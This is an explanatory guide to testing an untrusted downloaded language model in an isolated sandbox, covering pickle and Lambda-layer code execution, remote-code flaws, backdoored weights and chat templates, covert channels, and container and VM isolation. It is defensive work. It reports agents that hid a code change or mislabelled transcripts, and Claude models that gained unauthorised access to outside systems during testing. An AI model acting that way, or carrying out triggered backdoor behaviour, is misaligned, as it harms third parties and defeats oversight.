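# Running a Possibly Compromised AI Model in an Isolated Sandbox Without GPUs or Sensitive Data

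## What can a compromised model do, and what is a sandbox meant to stop?

A compromised AI model is one whose files, weights or accompanying code an attacker has altered, or whose behaviour its user has some other reason to distrust. The problem has grown as people have come to build on models published by strangers. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts more than 2.1 million and gains thousands more every day, too many to review by hand (*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, 2026). A common defence is to run a doubtful model in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what a program can read, write and connect to, and how much of the computer's resources it can use. A strict sandbox has no network connection, no passwords or private records, and no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally does most of a model's arithmetic.

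Suppose a small company wants an AI assistant for its customers, and one of its engineers finds a 70-billion-parameter model on a public site, under an account that nobody at the company knows. The engineer sensibly wants to try it before any customer does. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recommends testing such models in isolation before they go into production. The risks that the test must guard against depend on what the company has downloaded and on the machine that will run it.

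### Numbers, and the software around them

Most of the download is the model's weights, or parameters. Hugging Face's *Optimizing your LLM in production* explains that these are decimal numbers arranged in matrices and vectors. EleutherAI, a research group, calculates the bytes per parameter by dividing the number of bits by eight. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters therefore take up 140 gigabytes. Rounded to 4 bits each, they take up 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

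These numbers do nothing until an inference server, the software that runs a model, loads them from disk. The server converts a question into numbers, multiplies them by the model's matrices and converts the result back into text. It is an ordinary program that runs on the central processor (CPU), which also runs the operating system and nearly everything else. If the machine has a GPU, the server passes the multiplications to it, because a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. A CPU can do the same multiplications alone, but much more slowly.

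Programs access the hardware through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must send the kernel a request to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, and the kernel checks the program's permissions. To use a GPU, programs also need the GPU driver, a layer of privileged software on the host. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, so a serious flaw in it can endanger the whole machine.

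Engineers usually build a sandbox from containers or virtual machines. A container is an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by software called a hypervisor. Hostile code that takes over the kernel from inside a container therefore controls the host, while code that takes over a VM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Developers of AI software differ on how much this matters. llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, which covers a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, tells users to always put untrusted models in an isolated environment, and gives both containers and VMs as examples. The documentation of TorchServe, an inference server from the machine-learning project PyTorch, warns that loading an untrusted model package inside a container does not guarantee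 isolation.

Some models can book meetings, send emails and control lights by returning text that a separate application acts on. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* states that "The Model doesn't execute the function itself." A programmer gives the model a list of available functions. If a user then asks for romantic lighting, the model returns the name of a lighting function with a brightness and a colour setting. The programmer's application reads that reply and either dims the lights or rejects the request.

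A model's weights can do harm only through a program that somebody has chosen to run. That program's permissions limit the harm, which is why a sandbox can work. The software that runs the model can still be unsafe, though. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes models as layers of mathematical operations, but adds that programmers implement them in languages prone to memory errors. It therefore requires a sandbox around any model that processes complex data from untrusted sources.

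### Three kinds of compromise

The company's download could be bad because the package contains an attacker's code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes the usual model package as weights, settings for splitting text into pieces, and executable metadata. Some models also need their own Python code to load. Hostile code in the package can run even if the model doesn't work or is missing. It runs with the privileges of the process that loads the package, so if the engineer loads it from a personal account, the code can read whatever the engineer can read.

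In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face page that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and came with a program that stole passwords, login tokens and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Victims had to start the program by hand, as the page told them to. The page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks that figure was almost certainly inflated, so the number of real victims is unknown, and a high download count is a poor sign of safety.

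Such packages are rare among uploads. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites that spring. They recorded certain kinds of request that each model made to the kernel, such as requests to open files, start programs or use the network. They found 41 malicious models, about one in 3,500, all on Hugging Face, and classed two as real-world malware. One of those two opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. That model had been online for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because this method catches only code that does something harmful while the researchers are watching.

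Backdoored weights are a different problem, because the package may contain no hostile code. A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase. Safer file formats do not help against backdoors. The safetensors format, described in PyTorch's *Safetensors*, holds only numerical data and a simple header, so opening such a file cannot run an attacker's code, but the numbers may still encode a backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) likewise says that the format addresses the loading risk but not malicious model behaviour.

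The company also can't rely on having the weights checked. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on 22 models, five of them with backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. A tool like that can warn of a backdoor but can't establish that a model is safe to use. The maintainers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, say in their security guide that there is no good way to detect malicious models, so they recommend a sandbox.

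Tampering with a model's package can corrupt its answers, much as tampering with its weights can. Many packages include a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. In tests on eighteen models, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* showed that an altered template could produce triggered misbehaviour with the weights unchanged.

The remaining danger is that an agent (a model with tools) takes harmful actions itself, which can happen even if nobody has tampered with anything. Case studies from the AI developer Anthropic include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Harm can also spread beyond the user's own files. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised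 access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, from misconfigurations, in which somebody set the sandbox up wrongly. In recent evaluations inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find models making use of various misconfigurations. Although this is one developer's account of its own systems, it suggests that the small company should worry about a forgotten network connection before an ingenious escape.

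### What an attacker may want

An attacker who plants a compromised model may want data, credentials, computing power, a foothold in the network, or influence over the answers people get from the model. The table pairs each aim with the restriction that blocks it. Egress means network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

| Aim | What it could mean for the company | Restriction that denies it |
|---|---|---|
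| Data | Theft of customer records, contracts or the questions staff type in | No real data in the sandbox; no egress |
| Credentials | Theft of saved passwords, cloud keys or login tokens | No secrets in the sandbox; no egress |
| Computing power | Cryptocurrency mining at the company's expense | No GPU; caps on CPU time and memory; a fixed end to each run |
| Foothold in the network | Remote control of one machine, then access to others | No network in either direction; a VM that the company deletes after the test |
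| Corrupted outputs | Slanted summaries, faulty code, planted links | None, if people or programs act on the outputs |

The 41 malicious models are a small sample, but they give some idea of what attackers aim to do in practice. Thirty ran programs or scripts that a model has no reason to run, and fourteen made outbound connections or opened a channel for remote control. Ali and Case saw data theft once. They also had detection rules for mining and for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but found neither. Ransomware would achieve little in a well-made sandbox anyway, because it could encrypt only files that the company already planned to delete.

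Some entries in the right-hand column are barriers, while others leave something out of the sandbox altogether, which is the stronger protection. A block on egress works only if it is configured correctly and the kernel or hypervisor behind it remains secure. A password that was never in the sandbox stays safe even if every barrier fails. PyTorch's *Security Policy* advises against feeding sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox. The company should therefore test with invented questions about invented customers, however good its isolation looks. Leaving out the GPU works the same way, by removing both the hardware most useful for mining and its driver.

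The same restrictions partly protect against the other two kinds of compromise. A backdoored model in a sandbox can still produce its triggered answer, but it has no customer file to quote from. An agent can delete files, but they are dummies. However, if the engineer connects the agent to the company's real email account for a more realistic trial, it can send real email even though the inference server is isolated.

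### The harm that leaves with the answer

Corrupted outputs are the exception in the table because the output is the one thing the company needs to get out of the sandbox. Forbidding anyone to read it would make the test completely safe but also useless.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this in an office. An organisation adopts a backdoored model as an assistant for its email and support tickets. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking message with a few sentences in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The style triggers the backdoor, and the assistant inserts the attacker's text, an invitation to visit a website, into the summary or draft reply. This breaks no sandbox rule, because the model only reads a message and returns text, as it is supposed to. The damage begins when an employee trusts the summary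 or a customer follows the link.

Under a strict Chromium rule, developers must assume that an attacker who can control any input to a model controls all of its output. Software that receives the output should either process it inside another sandbox or accept only simple types, such as a list of numbers. This protects the receiving program from malformed data, but the output can still be false, even when it is only a list of numbers.

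For the small company, this danger starts during the trial, well before the first customer. Suppose the engineer asks the sandboxed model how to speed up a slow database and gets back a short script. Reading the script is harmless. But if the engineer tests it on a work laptop, it runs with the engineer's own permissions on a machine that has a network connection and saved passwords, and none of the restrictions in the table apply.

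## How can loading or running a model execute an attacker's code?

The script in the last example was harmless until the engineer ran it, but hostile code in a model's package can run without anyone deliberately starting it. Some runs as soon as the inference server opens the files, and some runs when the model computes an answer. The code may be in the saved model itself or in Python code the model needs, or it may exploit a bug in the program that reads the file.

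### Saved models that contain instructions

To save a model, a program converts the objects in its memory, such as matrices, layers and settings, into a sequence of bytes on disk. Rebuilding the objects from the stored file is called deserialization. Python, the main programming language of AI, has a built-in format called pickle that can store almost any object.

Pickle is flexible because a pickle file is a list of instructions, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a Python function by name and call it, which a harmless model may need to turn stored bytes back into a matrix. The format puts almost no limit on which functions a file can call, so an attacker can save a model file whose instructions start another program. That program starts while the file is loading, before anyone runs the model, and the model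 may work normally afterwards.

Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories (the public folders that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and the repositories that offered only pickle together had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers of leading open language models now tend to publish weights in safer formats, but some people who adapt and republish those models add a pickle file of training settings. The small company's 70-billion-parameter model could easily be one of these adaptations.

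Another way TensorFlow models can carry code is in a Lambda layer. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. Most layers are standard, so a saved file needs to record only their type, size and weights. Keras, a library for building TensorFlow models, also offers the Lambda layer, which holds a Python function written by the developer. This function is part of the model's calculation, so it can run when a program loads the model and again whenever the model makes a prediction.

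Szabo and Hadad (2025), in *Crypto Miner Attack*, showed that both methods could start a cryptocurrency miner on a machine with a GPU. For pickle, they added an instruction to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that downloaded and started the miner when the model was loaded. For Keras, they built a very small network with a Lambda layer that did the same without changing the network's calculations. They did not measure detection rates or mining income, so their work shows that the attack is possible, but not that it would be profitable or go unnoticed. A sandbox with no outbound network access would have stopped both versions, because each had to download the miner first.

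Szabo and Hadad recommend loading models only from trusted sources, checking cryptographic signatures, limiting the functions that deserialization can call, and scanning files for hidden code. They would avoid Lambda layers in production where possible and audit any that remain. In case malicious code gets through, they suggest containers, caps on resource use, up-to-date GPU drivers and libraries, logs of every model load, GPU monitoring and backups. They think scanning files in advance works far better than monitoring alone, but they ran no comparison. Signatures would do little for the small company because it doesn't know the publisher. A signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the publisher is trustworthy.

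Keras has a safe mode for rejecting files that contain such code, but several flaws have weakened it. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, records that Keras silently ignored the setting for .h5 files, the format that Szabo and Hadad used. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* describes a flaw that removed the protection for Lambda layers unless the programmer explicitly turned safe mode on. Another database, GCVE (2026), lists a flaw in a different kind of layer in Keras 3.13.0 that let an attacker's code run during inference, when the model computes an answer, even with safe mode on. An engineer who checked only that such a model loaded safely could have missed the attack.

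### Code that a model needs in order to work

Some models have a legitimate reason to include Python code. Libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contain code for common designs, so a model with one of these designs needs only its weights and a few settings. A model with a new design must also include code that defines how to use its weights. If the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, Transformers runs this code automatically while loading the model.

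Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of those they counted. Almost two-thirds of the repositories with custom code were for text generation, which is what the small company wants. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model from China, so custom code doesn't by itself indicate an attack. But a familiar name doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can copy a legitimate model and change its code, or take over a trusted maintainer's account.

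In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that used custom code to steal credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code ran before the library had read any weights. An AI agent had built the package and tried it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

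With trust_remote_code off, a model's own Python should not run, but programming errors have repeatedly undermined the setting. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Transformers. A single entry in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code from a repository of the attacker's choice. NVD lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives a narrower range in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*, starting at version 4.56.0 and including only machines with one additional package installed. Even so, users were exposed for about six months, until March 2026. Because the hostile code could be in a separate repository, someone who inspected the downloaded files might have found only an unusual line of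 configuration.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a second flaw, in Transformers 5.2.0, that let the configuration of one type of model override the user's refusal. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three more flaws in Diffusers, the company's library for image-generating models. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder case, in which some versions of Transformers saved a model's code to the user's disk before asking permission but did not run it without permission.

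vLLM, a popular inference server, lets users refuse to run a model's own code, but its developers have had to repair this safeguard several times. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* covers a flaw that made the server run a model's code during loading, before it handled any requests, even if the user had refused permission. In a later flaw, two of vLLM's files had that permission permanently switched on for particular models. This flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the repair in 0.18.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893 Detail* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* lists two earlier repairs to related parts of the program.

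The engineer should still keep the setting off and the software up to date, since that protects against ordinary attacks and known flaws. A sandbox also offers some protection against unreported flaws. If the sandbox has no outbound network access, a model can't fetch hostile code from another repository, though code already in the download can still run.

### Mistakes in the programs that read model files

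A model file that contains no executable code can still be dangerous if the program that reads it has a memory error. This risk applies to llama.cpp, a likely choice for testing a model without a GPU. It is written in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer, and it reads GGUF files, which each hold a model's weights, vocabulary and settings.

When llama.cpp opens a file, it calculates how much space each part needs, reserves that much memory and copies the data in. If the file gives an extremely large size, the calculation can overflow, much as a car's mileage counter returns to zero after its highest number. The program then reserves too little memory, and the data that doesn't fit overwrites whatever is stored next to that memory. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who controls the extra data may be able to make the program run their code.

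Researchers have reported several such errors in a short time. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes one in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), from a month later, describes an overflow in the code that reads GGUF files. The developers' fix missed some areas, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) records that a hostile file could still write at least 528 bytes beyond the reserved memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a different calculation in llama.cpp that could give a size of about 4 megabytes for data whose stated size was in the exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

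Attackers have so far had easier options than attacking a parser (the part of a program that reads a file). Kellas and colleagues say that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, which needs no flaw in the victim's software. A parser attack works only against versions with the specific flaw it exploits, so the small company is less likely to meet one. However, turning off custom code would not stop such an attack, and a scanner that looks for dangerous functions would not detect it.

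### What scanners and safe loaders catch

Model-sharing sites and their users use scanners to look for hostile files. Many scanners read a file without loading it and compare the functions it calls with a list of dangerous ones, so they can miss dangerous functions the list omits. Others load the model and monitor what it does, as Ali and Case did, but this takes longer.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five open-source tools on 3,000 malicious pickle models they had designed to avoid detection. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. Two tools caught none. Another caught all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular models that were probably harmless, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

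These figures apply to a determined attacker. On 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, the same five tools had an average detection rate of 94%. A scanner is therefore worth running to catch careless or familiar attacks, but a clean result doesn't justify skipping the sandbox. Clean results mean even less for custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on repositories that contained it, and none reported anything in the code that loading could trigger. The scanners mainly examine saved model files, so finding nothing doesn't show that the code was safe.

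A safe loader instead allows only approved functions and refuses all others. PyTorch's safe loader, the weights-only unpickler, is on by default in recent versions. But legitimate models sometimes need functions that are not on its short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader's default list does not allow. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some library developers turn the loader off so that their models will work, which leaves their users to rely on scanners.

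PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a longer list to suit each kind of model. It searches the source code of the library that created the model for the definition of the model's class, the template the library uses to build such models. It then records every type of object the model can contain, the types those objects can contain, and so on until it finds no new ones. If a type has a special function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall adds that function to the list.

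The result is two lists: the functions and types that a file may import, and the functions that it may also call. For most of the libraries in the study, the first list had between about 770 and 1,100 entries and the second had 61. PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file imports something that is not on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A benign model can therefore load even if it contains a leftover item that it doesn't need.

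Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners: ModelScan, which reads files without loading them, and ModelTracer, which monitors a model as it loads.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
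|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's safe loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall matched the security of PyTorch's loader and accepted 79.8% of the benign models, while PyTorch's loader accepted 62.3%. It took a median of 14 seconds to prepare the lists for a library and added under 2% to the typical loading time. PickleBall accepted every model from eleven libraries but only 15 of 51 from a popular image-recognition library, because those models used inconsistent names for the same functions. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

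Neither loader guarantees that a file is safe. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such attack. Pradhan and colleagues got one kind of malicious model past PyTorch's loader in 961 of 1,000 attempts. This attack works only if the victim first installs a software package from the attacker, so the engineer should treat any package that a model's instructions require as part of the untrusted download.

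### What a safe format leaves open

A safetensors file holds only data, so it has no functions for a loader to call and nowhere to store a layer's code. This prevents attacks through both pickle and Lambda layers. For the weights themselves, using safetensors is safer than relying on any scanner. Kellas and colleagues describe safetensors as a secure format that has passed independent audits.

The safetensors format protects the company only if the inference server loads the safetensors file. Many repositories also keep an older pickle copy of the same weights, and repositories with both formats have about 1.7 billion downloads a month. If the model exists only as a pickle file, converting it to safetensors can be dangerous too. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes a flaw in one of Transformers' conversion tools that let a malicious saved model run code while a user was converting it.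 The engineer therefore has to do the conversion inside the sandbox.

The format also doesn't protect the rest of the package. Custom Python code works the same way whether the weights are in safetensors or pickle, and so do the flaws that let a configuration file fetch code from elsewhere. The chat template can also be malicious. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a search of all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious GGUF model repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total.

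In two of the five repositories, the attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software that runs models does not read. Neither loading the model nor chatting with it started the program. An altered template made the model begin its replies with a command, and the program started only if the victim ran that command. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), the program could then steal passwords and mine the cryptocurrency Monero whenever the computer was idle. The other three repositories had templates designed to make AI agents download and run a script without asking anyone.

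黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the attacker behind the Windows program changed the templates only after people had begun downloading the models. An engineer who had tested an early copy would have seen nothing wrong, so the company should deploy the exact files it tested and treat any update as a new model. The same article cites an analyst at Spectrum Security, who says that safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file but does not prevent altered templates.

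| Route | When the code runs | Does using safetensors close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | During loading | Yes, if the server loads no pickle file as well |
| Lambda layer | During loading or prediction | Yes |
| Custom Python code | During loading, and often in use | No |
| Memory error in a parser | Usually while the program reads the file | No, though a simpler format leaves less room for mistakes |
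| Command in the model's reply | When a person or an agent runs it | No |

The engineer's safest choice is a model with safetensors weights and no custom code, but even that needs a sandbox because the software that reads the package may have flaws. If the model needs its own code, the sandbox becomes the main protection. In both cases the sandbox has to be in place before the engineer first loads the model, because the attacker's code may already have run by the time the engineer asks the model a question.

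## What does full isolation require?

To build the sandbox, the company must first decide what to block. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Here, the company is the customer, the model and its software are the program, and the attacker is the program's owner.

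Lampson set aside the separate danger that the program does its job badly. He saw no general technical remedy except certifying the program, but he thought the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. With a backdoored model, the customer is less likely to have that evidence, because the model may give wrong answers only when the trigger is present.

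### The rule of total isolation

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or keep the data in memory until the owner next uses the program. Other leaks use things that nobody designed for communication. Many systems stop a program from writing to a file that another program has open. The leaking program can therefore signal a one or a zero by opening or closing a file, while a second program tests whether the file is free. The leaking program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which another program on the same machine can detect as changes in speed.

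Lampson called this kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a way to send information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing. He pointed out that noise from other programs slows such a channel but doesn't close it, because suitable coding can get the message through as long as the sender has any effect on the machine's speed.

Lampson's rule of total isolation would prevent all of these leaks: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." The operating system counts as another program, so a confined program could not open a file or request more memory. Lampson considered the rule quite impractical. Even a program that makes no calls shares the processor with others, and the operating system still pauses and resumes it, which can affect the timing of everything else on the machine.

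Lampson's workable version allows a confined program to call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every channel that runs through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all, even in a moderately complex system. If a channel had to stay open, he wanted the customer to control what went into it. For instance, a program's bill could carry tens of bits to the program's owner, unless the customer calculated the amount from published prices. To hide timing signals, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses. A less wasteful option was to accept a small leak and limit its rate.

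The company can get closer to total isolation than Lampson's customer could, because that customer had real data and shared a computer with strangers. A leak needs something worth sending and someone to receive it, and a model that handles only invented customer records on a machine nobody else uses has neither. The rule about calls still matters, because if the engineer runs the model's database script on a work laptop, the confined model has in effect called an unconfined program.

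### The channels and their controls

A container or VM starts with its own files and can reach the host's files only if someone shares them. The engineer should share only the model's folder, and make it read-only so that hostile code cannot alter the copy the company may later deploy. Sharing a whole home folder would expose saved passwords. Sharing the container engine's control socket, a special file that programs use to start new containers, would usually be worse, because hostile code could use it to take over the host.

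Kernel calls are harder to restrict because the inference server can't work without them, but Linux has several ways to reduce them. It divides the administrator's powers into separate permissions called capabilities, which the engineer can remove. A filter called seccomp checks each kernel call against a list and refuses those the list doesn't allow. The manual for Podman, a popular container engine, includes a page called *security-opt.md* with options to use a custom seccomp list, prevent processes from gaining new privileges and hide chosen system files. Every call the filter allows still runs kernel code, which may have a bug.

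The network is simpler, since a test can run without it. According to Docker's *None network driver*, a container with its network set to "none" has only a loopback device, which carries traffic from the container back to itself. Blocking only some traffic is riskier. A company might block web traffic but still allow name lookups, which translate a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so data placed in the name can leave the sandbox. Some container networks also include their own lookup service so that containers can find one another, although Podman has a setting to disable it. The least safe choice is host mode, in which the container uses the host's network connection. Podman's *network.image.md* says that this gives the container full access to local system services.

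Credentials can enter a sandbox even if no one copies a password file into it. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Cloud machines also usually have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up details of the machine. If the company has given the machine a cloud identity, programs can also get temporary keys to the company's account there. A rule that blocks only the internet may leave this address reachable. The engineer should therefore start the sandbox with no environment variables, no cloud identity and no network.

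*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally explains why secrets and network access are dangerous together. Because nobody can predict how an agent will use what it has read, a cautious designer must assume that a secret has leaked if an agent has read it and can write to an outbound connection. The paper's containment framework can cut off outbound connections once an agent has read a sensitive file, and can let an agent use a credential without seeing its contents. The company's test needs neither measure because it needs no credentials.

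Linux presents most hardware to programs as special files, and an ordinary container gets only the ones that the container engine passes in. The engineer should pass in none of them, especially not the GPU's, because the GPU driver has flaws of its own. A VM instead has virtual devices, such as a simulated network card. These are software on the host that hostile code in the VM can attack, so the engineer should remove any that the test doesn't need.

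Limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes stop hostile code from freezing the host. With the 35-gigabyte version of the company's model on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, a 48-gigabyte memory cap leaves 13 gigabytes for the model's working memory and 16 for everything else on the machine. A cryptocurrency miner could still operate slowly within these limits until the run ends, but it would earn nothing because it could not submit its results without a network.

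Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise, hostile code could leave a file behind in one test and pick it up in another, or infect the next model the engineer tries. The engineer can prevent this by deleting the sandbox after each run and starting from a clean copy.

The output channel has to stay open, and the model could hide data in its replies. Plain English text uses 95 printable characters, so each character can encode up to about 6.6 bits. A reply of 1,000 characters could in principle hide about 820 bytes, and a 256-bit encryption key would fit in 39 characters. Limiting the length of replies therefore helps against bulk theft but not against the theft of a key, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox. If a chat window loads images or previews links automatically, it contacts whatever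 address the model has written from outside the sandbox, so the engineer should read replies as plain text.

| Channel | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Share only the model's folder, read-only | Whatever the attacker put in that folder |
| Kernel calls | Remove capabilities; filter calls; run as an ordinary user | Bugs in the calls that the filter allows |
| Network and name lookups | No network device except loopback | Bugs in the kernel's own networking code |
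| Credentials and metadata service | Empty environment; no cloud identity; no network | Nothing, if no secret ever enters |
| Devices | Pass in no hardware; remove spare virtual devices | The processor and its caches |
| Processor, memory and time | A cap on each; a fixed end to the run | Slow work within the caps; timing signals to other programs on the machine |
| Stored state | Delete the sandbox after each run | Logs and answers that the engineer keeps |
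| Outputs | Plain text, limited length, no automatic actions | False or harmful content; hidden data |

### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

Most of these controls depend on software that may have flaws. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the isolation. A smaller base is generally safer because it gives an attacker less code to search for flaws.

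| Boundary | Main parts of the trusted computing base | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The container software and the host's Linux kernel | Almost none |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses | Some speed |
| Lightweight VM | A hypervisor with few virtual devices, and often the host's kernel | A slightly slower start |
| Full VM | A hypervisor with more virtual devices, and often the host's kernel | A second operating system to install |
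| Separate machine with no network | Its own hardware, and any drive that people carry to and from it | A computer |

Ordinary containers have a poor recent record. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) covers several flaws in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers. One, with a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, let a hostile container crash the host or break out completely. Careful settings would have helped. According to runc's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm*, rootless containers, which an ordinary user starts without administrator rights, entirely prevented the attacker from gaining extra privileges through that flaw. In *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2*, runc's maintainers urge everyone to use user namespaces, a Linux feature that can give an administrator inside the container only an ordinary user's rights outside it.

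Such settings don't reliably protect against flaws in the kernel itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) recounts an engineer's attempt to break out of one of the company's own containers through a newly published kernel flaw. The engineer concluded that attackers could exploit the flaw and that a customer's default controls probably would not stop them. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* describes another flaw, a memory error in the kernel's networking code that can give an attacker control of the host. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which a hostile model package makes possible. Turning off the network may not protect against this class of flaw, because a program in a container without a connection can still request network sockets from the kernel.

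A kernel flaw is more dangerous when customers share a machine. Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes to other companies, disclosed that hostile code inside its sandboxes could have reached a kernel flaw before the repair. On machines shared by several customers, the flaw could have affected cached data visible to other customers' sandboxes. Daytona saw no escape to the host and no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and it repaired its machines within 12 hours of the public announcement.

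gVisor, a program from Google, adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It is an imitation kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself, so hostile code rarely deals with the real kernel directly. Lu and colleagues counted 37 published flaws in Docker over ten years, five of them with severity scores above 9, and only one in gVisor. The gVisor figure looks too low. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* lists at least three, including the one in NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, which let ordinary users open restricted files. Three is still far fewer than 37, but Docker has many more users and has probably had more scrutiny.

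Lu and colleagues give gVisor the same security rating as a VM. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, disagree because gVisor still depends on a kernel and file system shared with the host. They work for Edera, which makes a competing product, but they are right about the shared kernel. An attacker who got control of gVisor would be inside an ordinary program on the host, and would still have to break through the host's kernel but not a hypervisor.

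Lightweight VMs, such as those used by Kata Containers and Firecracker, have only a few virtual devices, so they start almost as fast as containers. Moore and Zenla object that Firecracker and similar systems use the hypervisor built into Linux, which keeps the host's kernel in the trusted computing base. The helper programs on the host are another weak point. GitLab's advisories for the Kata Containers Go package list two escapes from Kata in 2026, both through the program that shares folders between the host and the VM. In one of the affected configurations, that program ran on the host with administrator rights and no sandbox of its own. The engineer can avoid this class of flaw by copying the model to a virtual disk and sharing no folders.

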